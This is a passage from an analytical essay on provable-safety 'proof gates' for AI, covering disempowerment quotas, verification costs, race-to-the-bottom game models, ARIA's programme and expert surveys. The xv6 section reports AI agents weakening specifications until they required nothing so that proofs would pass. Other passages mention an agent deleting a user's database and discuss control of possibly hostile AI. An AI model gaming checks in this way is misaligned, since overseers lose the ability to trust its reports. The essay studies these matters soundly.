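The 100 organisations could use this method. If a country wants people to keep at least 500 of the 1,000 decisions, it could require each organisation to leave at least five to people, since 100 × 5 = 500. Each organisation's gate could then block a sixth handover without knowing what the others are doing. Proof gates can therefore protect a total in principle, if somebody has divided it into quotas beforehand.

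Equal quotas would suit some organisations badly, since a hospital may have eight decisions that people ought to make and a warehouse only one. A more flexible rule would let any organisation hand over a decision as long as 500 remain with people overall. That rule can fail when two organisations check at the same moment. If 501 decisions remain with people, each organisation sees that its own handover would leave 500, so both go ahead and 499 remain.

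This is the same problem as in the cash machine example. Bailis and colleagues prove that independent actions are guaranteed to preserve a rule only if merging their separately valid results always gives a valid result. The flexible rule does not meet this condition, so the organisations would have to consult a shared record before each handover.

The delay from coordination would hardly matter. Bailis and colleagues calculate that coordination between Virginia and Oregon limits a database to about 12 conflicting operations a second, which is very slow for an online shop but more than enough for organisations deciding whether to automate their hiring. The hard part is getting every organisation to obey the record, including those that would profit by ignoring it.

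Deciding what the record should count is also hard. A fixed number isn't enough, because new organisations may use AI from the start. If 100 of them join and each lets AI make all ten of its decisions, people still make 500 decisions, but that is now a quarter of the total instead of half. The limit would have to be a share of all decisions, including those made by organisations that don't exist yet.

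Some decisions also matter far more than others. An organisation could meet its quota by leaving staff only trivial choices, such as office stationery. But if the 100 decisions left to people include the power to overrule the other 900, they may have lost very little influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents human agency as a number from 0 to 1 but treats its value as partly a moral judgement. It leaves open how influence is distributed among people and which decisions they can still contest. According to the same analysis, dependence on machines need not lead to disempowerment.

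The reverse error is to count decisions that people make only formally, as when somebody approves a thousand AI recommendations a day. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, argues that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the AI steers such teams away from human values but they win because they are faster, important work will drift from what people want, even though the shared record would still list a human decision every time.

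Even with a good measure, somebody would have to enforce the quotas. A quota costs an organisation money whenever AI would do the job better, so each organisation has reason to evade its own quota while hoping that the others keep theirs. Only an authority above all of them could prevent this, and anyone who wanted power would have reason to capture that authority. It would also be one of the institutions that Kulveit and co-authors expect to stop listening to people.

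*Position* proposes taxing tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, and urges governments to adopt the tax before they lose the incentive to do so. Tokens are much easier to count than influence. But a government that lived off a token tax would depend on AI much as a rentier state depends on oil. The tax might therefore add to the problem unless it also slowed the replacement of workers or gave people an income that the state couldn't easily withdraw.

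Chin expects much of the work on gradual loss of control will have to happen downstream, by managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met. Gates could enforce some of the resulting rules, but legislatures, unions and welfare systems would have to do most of this work.

### Does verification speed up the handover?

A gate may contribute to the loss of influence as well as fail to detect it, because it could make organisations feel safe enough to remove people. Suppose that without proofs the 100 organisations would trust AI with only three decisions each. People would then keep 700 decisions instead of 100, so the gates would be responsible for 600 of the 900 handovers.

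Greater trust in AI is one of the aims of ARIA's programme. In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann looks forward to AI that people can trust in domains that now require "human-in-the-loop oversight at every step". She considers it a loss when organisations forgo useful applications because they lack that trust, and she says guarantees would help in areas such as balancing the electricity grid and designing clinical trials. Yet she also worries in the thesis that institutions may lose the channels through which people keep them in line. A person who checks every step and can refuse to continue is one of those channels, though a small one.

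How much gates speed up automation depends on whether mistrust is what holds it back. In ordinary software it often isn't. Alexey Grigorev let an agent destroy his database because its reasoning looked sound, and many users switch off their agents' sandboxes. People like these will hand over decisions with or without proofs, so a gate mostly makes the handover safer. In power grids and medicine, regulators usually want strong evidence before they let a machine act alone, so a proof could persuade them to allow it. Errors in these fields can also kill people, so both the benefit of verification and its effect on human oversight will probably be greatest there.

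Ammann responds to the worry about oversight by arguing that verified work can be easier for people to direct. Her programme funds tools that would point out the decisions people need to make, help them express what they want, and show where a choice came from. She hopes a small team of people will be able to direct and check the work of a much larger number of AI agents, and rely on the results.

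This is a good reply about control of the AI. A specification gives people a text they can read, dispute and change, which a neural network's weights do not. A manager who writes clear rules for nine automated decisions may even have more control over those decisions than over ninety clerks who each interpret the rules differently.

If five people with good tools can direct work that once took 500, the institution remains under human control, but only those five are in charge and the other 495 are no longer needed. Kulveit and co-authors worry about people like the 495, whose influence came partly from being needed. Readable specifications would help these people only if they could see the specifications too and somebody had to answer their objections.

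### Doubts about the threat model

Some critics think gradual disempowerment is not really a separate danger. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the convincing versions depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. Even if nobody earned wages, people would still own capital and could have AI invest it. If AI systems earned money, competition might push their pay down to what it costs to run them, and governments could tax the rest. People with money would also still influence culture through what they buy.

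Davidson finds it especially hard to see how the leaders of the main states and AI companies would lose power if their AI were aligned. There are few of them, they could ask truthful AI advisers where things were heading, and they would have strong reasons to cooperate. He guesses that a future in which alignment is solved but all humans lose power is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

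In the comments on *Gradual Disempowerment*, a co-author replied that owning capital protects people only while a state enforces their property rights. Another reply noted that someone who loses their savings today can usually go back to work, which would be impossible if nobody needed human labour. The co-author also doubted that the people formally in charge would remain so in practice. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, although he has little say over how much it collects or how it spends the money. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I fought Parliament to keep his and was beheaded.

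Davidson argues persuasively against the idea that everyone will lose power, but much less persuasively against the idea that most people will. He accepts that markets and competition could leave a small elite in control without anyone seizing power. For the 495 people the institution no longer needs, it may make little difference that the other five are still in charge.

If Davidson is right, proof gates matter more than they would if people's loss of influence were a separate threat. A gate can block some of the harm from misaligned AI. Where an elite is gaining power, the gate's effect depends on who controls the specifications. Davidson also argues that not handing decisions to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. On that view, faster handovers could be a benefit of gates.

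However, that benefit requires AI that serves the people its decisions affect, and a proof shows only that an output meets its specification. An insurance company could verify that its AI rejects every claim the contract allows it to reject. The system would be correct and perfectly aligned with the company, but customers might reasonably prefer a fallible human who sometimes gives them the benefit of the doubt.

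Davidson tried to build a stronger version of the threat model himself. In one variant, companies stop offering AI that tells unwelcome truths because customers prefer flattery, so nobody gets a clear warning. He found this coherent but not very likely. If it happened, gates would do little against it, because flattery is ordinary conversation.

He also suggests that people can deal with gradual problems as they emerge, with better information and help from AI. That works only if they can still take back the decisions they have handed to AI. The 100 organisations could maintain that ability by having staff make one in twenty of the automated decisions themselves, which is 45 a month. If staff err 4 per cent of the time and the AI 1 per cent, this would add about 1.35 errors a month. A gate could enforce the sampling, but someone would have to include it in the specification, because a specification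 that only minimises errors would rule it out.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, August 2026) raises a different objection to the threat model. It criticises Kulveit and co-authors for including only feedback that makes matters worse and for treating society as largely passive. Disruptive technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, China and the European Union because their institutions are very different. The paper uses the term "social singularity" for the idea that the expectation of extremely powerful AI might cause enough upheaval to change its development before it arrives.

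These points make a smooth, worldwide loss of influence look unlikely, but they don't show that resistance will succeed. Jedlička grants that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived and that some paths may still end in disempowerment. Strikes are also hard to rely on, because they work when employers need the strikers. If AI removes that need, workers will have the most bargaining power early on, when the danger is still hard to see.

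If Jedlička is right, the rules on automation will come from political conflict and will differ between countries. Suppose half of the 100 organisations are in a country whose unions win a law requiring each organisation to leave five decisions to people, while the other half leave only one. People then make 50 × 5 + 50 × 1 = 300 decisions instead of 100. Competition from the organisations without the law might eventually weaken it, but gates could enforce it well in the meantime. For example, a rule that a named manager must approve every dismissal applies to each output separately, so a checker can require the manager's signature but can't ensure that the manager considered the case carefully.

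Workers could therefore use proof gates to protect what they win while employers still need their labor. The rule would still bind employers after that need ended, but only if employers could not change the specification on their own.

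## Who will pay for proof gates in a race?

A developer that installs a proof gate spends labour and time on it and loses business, and the gate protects only the outputs that pass through it. This can be worthwhile against accidents, because a hospital that gates its own scripts avoids its own accidents whatever other hospitals do. Under the other threat models, the gate's value depends much more on what rivals do. A misaligned AI that a rival runs without a gate can harm everyone, criminals and plotters can choose an ungated model, and an organisation that ignores a limit on handing decisions to AI can undercut those that respect it.

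Suppose four developers each account for a quarter of the risk from misaligned AI, and only one installs a gate. In the formula f = r × c × w × p, coverage falls from 0.7 to 0.175, and the share of risk removed falls from about 0.3 to 0.07.

### What a proof costs

Before AI could write proofs, they cost too much for most software. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), which describes an operating system built on the seL4 microkernel, puts seL4's cost at about 12 person-years for 8,500 lines of code, or $350 a line, for a total of roughly $3 million. Proofs also tend to be much longer than the programs they cover. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), a review of why formal methods have had little practical impact, the CompCert compiler has about 6,000 lines of code and 32,000 lines of proof.

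Proof effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's length, so a specification ten times as long takes about 100 times the work. Engineers can avoid much of this by dividing a system into parts. If ten parts each have a tenth of the specification, each takes a hundredth of the work, so all ten together take a tenth. This works only if the parts interact in simple ways.

Changing verified software also takes a lot of work. When seL4's developers added one feature that affected many existing proofs, reverifying the kernel took about a person-year. The computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had warned of this in 1979. They thought a sufficiently fanatical researcher might spend two or three years verifying a program, but only if assured that nobody would change it. Steve Omohundro, in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, blames their essay for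 setting computer science back by decades. But they were right about the labour, and that changed little until recently.

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) report verifying xv6, a small teaching operating system, with the help of AI agents. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the agents wrote about 1.27 million lines of definitions and proofs. The work took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus computer rental.

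Most of the cost was the researchers' time. If both worked all 102 days, they spent about 0.56 person-years. At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, labour and subscriptions come to about $17 a line, a twentieth of the seL4 figure even before adjusting for inflation. The comparison is rough because the two proofs cover different things. The xv6 proof covers several processor cores running at once but, unlike later seL4 proofs, it doesn't show that one program's data can't leak to another.

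The saving on updating proofs when code changes may matter more. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proofs 26 times for new versions of xv6. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two human prompts, and the longest took about 12 hours.

Other recent results also show low computing costs. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) reports two computer-checked proofs of about 2,000 lines each, which each cost roughly $140 in model use. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) reports spending about $25,000 on subscriptions and servers for a famous and much harder theorem, though the project also needed three engineers and a group of mathematicians. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person directed AI agents to build a verified system, from an application down to a chip design, in five weeks of evenings and weekends. It argues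 that verification is now worth its cost because nobody could use so much AI-written work without it. If that holds for ordinary companies, they will install gates without persuasion, but so far the evidence is one enthusiast's project.

The work of writing and checking specifications has probably fallen less than the work of proving. To know what the main xv6 theorem means, a reader has to trust or understand about 4,600 lines of definitions and a processor model of about 21,000 lines. Early in the project, agents often changed a function's specification to make the proof easier, sometimes until it required nothing of the function. Near the end, when Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent whether everything was finished, it replied that the theorem about surviving crashes was empty because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the disk. An agent had recorded this in a long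 design document that neither researcher had read in full.

Suppose writing and reviewing specifications makes up a fifth of a proof gate's cost, and finding proofs makes up the rest. If finding proofs becomes a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls to about 21 per cent of the original, and further progress in proof search can't bring it below 20 per cent.

A gate also causes delay. Checking the whole xv6 development takes about 81 minutes on a 24-core machine, far longer than the milliseconds Necula and Lee measured for tiny programs. A later version in Lean checks about five times faster. Some useful outputs also have no proof. The original xv6 could list its running programs even when the rest of the kernel had frozen, which helped students find their mistakes. The feature ignored the kernel's locks, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich removed it from the verified version.

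### A model of the race

A developer may accept these costs when it has time and refuse them when a rival is close behind. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model a race in which teams can get ahead by neglecting safety. It works as follows:

- There are n teams, and each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
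- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The number e, between 0 and 1, measures enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But it also makes its AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

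s = µ / (e × n)

or s = 1 if that number is greater than 1.

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, the chance is 80 per cent. If the two teams are only half as hostile (e = 0.5), they choose complete safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

In this model, knowing more about capabilities raises the risk of disaster. If two fully hostile teams know their own capabilities, or each other's as well, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent at µ = 1. A team that learns it is behind has reason to take risks to catch up. Adding teams usually increases the danger, but when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, it can reduce the danger by making a weak and reckless team less likely to win.

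If proofs took less work to produce, a team would gain less of a head start by skipping them. Halving the amount that each unit of safety takes off a team's score would have the same effect as doubling µ. In the no-information case with e = 1, this would cut the chance of disaster from 50 per cent to zero with two teams, but only from 80 to 60 per cent with five.

Armstrong and colleagues assume a single winner and a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. Those assumptions fit a catastrophe from misaligned AI much better than an accident with a customer's database, where the careless company bears much of the loss.

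### When does skipping the gate pay?

A simpler model shows what would persuade a developer to install a gate. Two developers, A and B, each earn 100 a year when they compete on equal terms. A gate costs its owner 20. If only one of them has a gate, the other is faster and accepts more kinds of work, so it takes 30 of the owner's business. Each ungated developer also causes an expected loss of 30 to itself and 30 to its rival. The numbers are invented. In each cell, A's result comes first:

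| | B installs a gate | B skips the gate |
|---|---|---|
| **A installs a gate** | 80, 80 | 20, 100 |
| **A skips the gate** | 100, 20 | 40, 40 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. If B installs a gate, A earns 100 by skipping and 80 by installing one. If B skips, A earns 40 by skipping and 20 by installing. Whatever B does, A earns 20 more by skipping. The same is true for B, so both skip and earn 40 each, when they could have earned 80 each by both installing gates.

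Let g be the cost of a gate, t the business that moves to an ungated rival, and h the harm an ungated developer does to itself. Skipping pays whenever g + t is greater than h, and here 50 is greater than 30. The harm to the rival doesn't enter into the choice. Three changes could reverse the result:

| | Rival has a gate: install or skip | Rival has no gate: install or skip |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 or 100 | 20 or 40 |
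| Gate costs 5 and loses 10 of business | 95 or 80 | 55 or 40 |
| Developers must pay for harm to each other | 80 or 70 | 50 or 40 |
| Buyers prefer proofs, so 15 of business moves to the gated developer | 80 or 55 | 65 or 40 |

Cheaper proofs make the gate worth using only if they also reduce the lost business. If the gate cost 5 but still lost 30 of business, g + t would be 35 and skipping the gate would still be more profitable. Faster proof search reduces delay, but it can't win back customers who want work that has no formal specification.

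Liability works when a court can measure the harm and the developer can pay for it, as with a deleted database. A company worth $10 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay for at most 1 per cent of it, so the threat of a lawsuit has little effect on its decisions about catastrophic risks, and none if the catastrophe would leave nobody alive to sue.

Buyers will demand proofs when the proofs protect them, so a hospital may insist on a verified mail server. Buyers have much less reason to pay for a gate that stops other customers from misusing the same AI. Gates against accidents and break-ins could therefore become common in the market while little is done about misuse or power concentration. A government that wants to use AI against its opponents might prefer a supplier without a gate.

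### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA originally wanted to change the incentives in this race worldwide. In the first thesis for its Safeguarded AI programme, published in February 2024 and later revised, David Dalrymple hoped to show that AI behind a gatekeeper could outperform existing methods in at least one valuable area, such as balancing an electricity grid. This might lead to a scientific consensus that people could get much of the value of powerful AI while using it only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Governments and companies could then agree to use it only that way.

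Dalrymple supported this with a two-player model of his own. Its result depends mostly on how many years the restrictions would last and what fraction of unconstrained AI's profits gated AI would earn in the meantime. He guessed that people at the time expected 30 years and 3 per cent. On those figures the game is a deadlock, in which both players would rather race than both accept gates. With somewhat better figures it becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If a successful programme persuaded people to expect 13 years and 6 per cent, the game would become a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to accept gates if the other does too.

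He hoped that gated AI would earn about 17 per cent of the full profit for the first ten years and all of it after that. At his discount rate of 5.33 per cent, those ten years account for about 41 per cent of the present value of a constant yearly profit, so gated AI would earn about 66 per cent of the total. Even on this hopeful estimate, developers would give up about a third of the value, most of it early on.

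The model also assumes that losing a race between gated systems is worth at least 99 per cent as much as winning it, because the project would be multilateral. This assumption is generous, since companies and countries that race usually expect the winner to keep most of the gains. The model's results also depend on the chance of disaster. As that chance rises, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, and finally to one where everyone wants a gate regardless of what the others do. A government that thinks misalignment is unlikely may therefore refuse an agreement that a more worried government considers obviously sensible.

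The programme's machine-learning strand was meant to answer the objection that verifiable AI could not compete. One organisation would train a system to control something complex in simulation, prove limits on its failures, and show that it outperformed systems without proofs. In November 2025, close to the application deadline, ARIA announced that it had stopped choosing a team for the main phase. Dalrymple said that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities. He had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed.

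Ammann explained in May 2026 that the programme had moved the £18 million set aside for machine learning into its mathematical tools. It had also shifted its focus from gatekeepers to making society more resilient, starting with secure software, because "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely".

The first of these two changes is fairly good news about cost, because ARIA no longer has to pay for abilities that AI companies are developing themselves. Dalrymple also expected those companies to use ARIA's free tools as training material, which they might do without any agreement. But cancelling the strand also removed the planned demonstration that a system with guarantees could beat its competitors. The programme's remaining applications will have to supply that evidence.

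The second change weakens the claim that gates could become a condition for deploying powerful AI everywhere. Much of the case for gates against misalignment and misuse depends on universal adoption, because one developer without gates can cause a disaster or serve the criminals whom others refuse. The case for verified software in a hospital is unaffected, because the software works even if no other hospital uses it. A ten-year plan also loses value if very powerful AI arrives much sooner, even if every government has agreed to the plan.

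In the original thesis, Dalrymple also warned that success in the machine-learning strand would reduce accidents but make AI misuse substantially easier. He therefore wanted that work done under tight security and published only after review, while the mathematical tools would be open by default. For a researcher mainly worried about misuse, the cancellation of the machine-learning strand may be no great loss.

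### Could restricted AI compete?

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues against building only verified tools instead of generally capable AI. He says such tools would be uncompetitive, because ordinary software won't outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best. They would also leave some tasks to other AI, and society would still have to deal with its risks.

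He also considers the arrangement unstable, because a few lines of code can turn a tool into an agent that acts by itself. Someone can ask the tool which action would be best, have it write that action as commands for a robot, and repeat this in a loop.

Omohundro replied that nobody is proposing to eliminate machine learning, because a gate checks only the answer, not how the AI found it. In his view, an AI that takes formal problems and returns answers with proofs could solve any problem people want solved, so it doesn't need goals of its own or freedom to act in the world. He agreed that people could easily turn tools into agents and said this is why the surrounding infrastructure has to be secure. Governments could manage the problem more easily if powerful AI required trillion-dollar data centres, but he noted that small models were already doing well at mathematics, so dangerous AI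 might eventually run on a phone.

Omohundro answers part of the first objection well, since an AI-written program with a proof can be as fast as one without. But "any problem" is too broad, because people pay AI to advise, teach and write for them, and much of this work has no formal specification. Dalrymple's estimate that gated AI might earn 17 per cent of unconstrained AI's profits suggests that even advocates expected to give up most of the market at first. That figure was a hope from 2024, and cheaper proofs may have raised it since.

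Hatfield-Dodds is right that restricting the AI alone would not last, because a gate at the AI's developer can't stop a user from sending the AI's answers to a robot that checks nothing. As with DNA synthesisers, the location of the gate matters. If the robot itself accepts only commands that come with a valid proof, the user gains nothing from this workaround. But the robot's owner must want this protection, or a law must require it.

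### Proofs between rivals

Rivals who would each accept proof gates if the other did may still fail to agree, because neither can tell whether the other is cheating. Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that proofs can help here, because each side can check them without trusting the other. Her examples include proofs that a DNA sequence has not been flagged as potentially dangerous and that a group of computers used no more than a set amount of computation to train a model. She says an assurance based on tests and simulated attacks is harder to accept unless the developer also reveals a lot of sensitive information.

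Suppose two developers agree to limit the computation they use for training. Each chip could keep a signed count of its operations, and a program could add up the counts and compare the total with the limit. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer could show its rival that the total was below the limit without disclosing the counts or anything about the model. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowledge of capabilities makes teams more reckless, so an advantage of such a proof is that it reveals much less about capabilities than an inspection of the model would.

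The two developers in the payoff table show how such proofs could sustain an agreement. Suppose they choose every year whether to install a gate, and δ is the chance that the race continues for another year. Each installs a gate until it catches the other without one, and after that neither does. A developer that keeps the agreement earns 80 a year, while one that cheats earns 100 in the first year and 40 in every later one. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if δ is at least 1/3. If cheating takes two years to discover, the cheater earns 100 twice, and δ has to be at least 0.58. Fast, reliable checks therefore make agreements possible even when the race is less likely to continue.

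Proof gates don't help if a one-year lead decides the race, because the victim then has no chance to respond. A valid proof about one data centre also doesn't cover a second one that the developer has hidden, so somebody has to count the chips and make sure that nobody has tampered with them. Both sides must also want an agreement, and ARIA now doubts that they will in time.

Ammann adds that developers could reuse a world model and specification for many AI systems, which would spread the cost. Sharing would help most in areas such as electricity grids, where many companies need similar rules. But a clause missing from a shared specification would leave every developer using it exposed.

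### Pacing and pre-release access in 2026

Some AI companies are now asking for limits on the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law for the leading developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would serve the companies it is supposed to restrain.

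None of these measures requires a proof. A developer could offer one as evidence in a risk assessment, but tests would satisfy the same requirement. The waiting period might still make gates more attractive. If every developer has to wait two months anyway, a developer can spend that time writing specifications for the systems its new model will control without falling behind its competitors. An update like those to the xv6 proofs would fit easily into two months, but verifying a new kernel from scratch, at 102 days, would not.

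The US government's framework also relies on access to models, not on proofs. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary arrangement in which officials could examine the strongest models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Rivals and the public therefore can't check what officials look for or whether they treat every company alike. Published specifications with proofs would be easier to check, but officials would first have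 to decide what a system must never do.

Companies that try to agree among themselves to use proof gates risk antitrust claims. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. The suit concerns the slowdown and would not require or forbid proofs. But a private pact to sell powerful AI only behind gates could attract a similar claim, because it would also restrict what competitors offer. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

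A law requiring gates for particular uses, such as DNA synthesisers or grid controllers, would make a private pact unnecessary and impose the same burden on every domestic competitor. Foreign rivals could still skip the gate unless their own governments passed similar laws or buyers refused their products. A single large buyer, such as a national health service, could also demand proofs for the software it buys without waiting for developers or governments to agree.

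## Why do researchers with different threat models rank provable safety differently?

Researchers who agree on what proof gates do can still disagree about their value, because gates remove a large share of some risks and almost none of others. Someone who expects most of the harm to come from misaligned AI will value gates more than someone who expects it to come from a coup. But a researcher may also rank gates low because they seem unlikely to work, and readers can't tell which reason applies from the ranking alone.

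### A worked example

Suppose a funder can pay for either proof gates or, at the same cost, a governance programme of audits, licences and limits on who may control powerful AI. The table gives the share of each risk that each option would remove. It also gives the weight that two researchers, A and B, assign to each risk, which is the risk's share of all the harm that the researcher expects from AI. The numbers are invented, but those for gates follow the earlier formula, f = r × c × w × p, with values near zero set to zero.

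| | Accidents | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share that gates remove | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Share that governance removes | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| A's weights | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B's weights | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

To score a programme, each researcher multiplies the share it removes by the weight of the risk and adds up the results. For A, gates score

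0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.15 ≈ 0.21

so A expects gates to prevent about 21 per cent of all the harm. Governance scores only 0.07. With B's weights, gates score 0.08 and governance scores 0.10. A therefore ranks gates first and B ranks governance first, although they agree about what both programmes would achieve.

B's preference is narrow. The two programmes would tie if B's weights moved about a ninth of the way towards A's, which would raise B's weight on misalignment from 15 to 20 per cent.

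A's preference for gates looks much more secure, but 0.18 of their 0.21 score comes from misalignment. Suppose A reads the critics and decides that gates would remove only 5 per cent of misalignment risk instead of 30. Gates then score 0.06 against 0.07 for governance, and A's ranking flips too. Doubt about feasibility has had the same effect as a different threat model, even though A still thinks that misalignment will cause 60 per cent of the harm.

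Researcher B and this doubting version of A, researcher C, both rank governance first. But if gates did remove 30 per cent of misalignment risk, C would rank gates first and B would not.

With the other numbers in the example unchanged, the threat model affects the choice only if gates remove between about 6 and 42 per cent of misalignment risk. In that range, somebody with A's weights prefers gates and somebody with B's weights prefers governance. Both choose governance below that range and gates above it.

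Rankings also depend on how well the alternative works. If governance were only half as effective as assumed in the table, its score with B's weights would fall to 0.05, and B would prefer gates. If gates made power concentration 10 per cent more likely, as they might when a plotter controls the specification, B's score for gates would fall from 0.08 to 0.06, while A's score for them would hardly change.

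### What experts say in surveys

Three recent surveys bear on this, but none of them directly links a person's threat model to a ranking of provable safety.

In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk, defined as human extinction or permanent disempowerment, asked attendees how the field should change its use of resources. Fifty-nine people who agreed to have their answers published rated areas of work from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Work on AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, averaged +0.78, while work on takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. Attendees could also pick up to three of 14 fields that most needed significantly more resources. Fifteen per cent picked technical AI safety research, which came tenth, behind advocacy, policy and relations between China and the United States.

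These answers look like B's, but they don't show that attendees considered misalignment the smaller danger, because the question was about changes to current spending. Somebody with A's weights could ask for less work on misalignment if it already received nearly all the money. One respondent said the answers "focus primarily on which ones seem most neglected". A critic of the survey also found the question confusing, since some people may have asked for more of everything while others assumed a fixed total, where any increase requires a cut elsewhere.

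The same critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and had then recommended memos in favour of work on human takeover. The critic guessed that the guests represented about 30 per cent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organiser accepted that the event selected for a certain outlook but thought many guests had answered before reading the memos. Another commenter named groups with different views, including academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. The averages describe an influential circle and may not hold for AI safety researchers in general.

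O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked about research programmes more directly. They invited 515 specialists to rate technical research areas from a list of 105, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. The specialists rated two things from 1 to 5:

- Importance was agreement that solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in losses.
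- Tractability was agreement that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to rank the 76 areas that had at least three ratings for each. Enough people rated provable safety for it to appear, under two headings. "Building verifiable and robust AI architectures" includes guaranteed safe AI, while "formal verification of AI systems" means proving properties of AI models and algorithms. Neither is quite the same as a gate on outputs. The table compares them with two other ways of keeping powerful AI in check:

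| Research area | People rating it | Importance | Tractability | Rank out of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 9 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 4 |
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 15 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 12 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 45 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 11 | 3.82 | 3.09 | 54 |

The most useful comparison is with control mechanisms, which aim to get safe work out of AI systems that may be hostile, for example by monitoring their outputs. Ammann writes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that her approach and control aim at similar levels of AI capability and that both try to contain the AI without necessarily aligning it. The specialists rated control and provable safety almost equally important but thought control much more tractable, so tractability accounts for nearly all of the gap between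 control in 15th place and provable safety in 45th. But only four people rated control, so one different opinion could have changed its rank considerably.

Verifiable architectures also divided the specialists more than any other area. The standard deviation of their ratings was about 1.6 points for importance and 1.7 for tractability, compared with about 0.7 for both in agent monitoring. The question about importance assumed that the research had succeeded, so doubts about its success should not have affected the answers. Differing threat models could explain the spread in importance ratings, but O'Brien and colleagues didn't ask the specialists which threats they had in mind.

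There are other reasons to treat these scores with caution. Specialists chose which categories to rate based on their expertise, so the modest scores for provable safety came from people who knew the field. Other specialists may have rated their own fields more generously. The survey deliberately left out governance, and too few people rated methods for preventing power concentration, so it can't show how specialists would choose between A's favourite programme and B's. The ratings also predate the cheap AI-written proofs of 2026, which would probably raise the tractability scores.

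*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the weights in the example. It reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts rated 24 risks anonymously over three rounds and could revise their ratings after reading one another's reasons. A catastrophe meant, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming no new precautions, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe within five years was 21.5 per cent for dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0 per cent for power centralisation.

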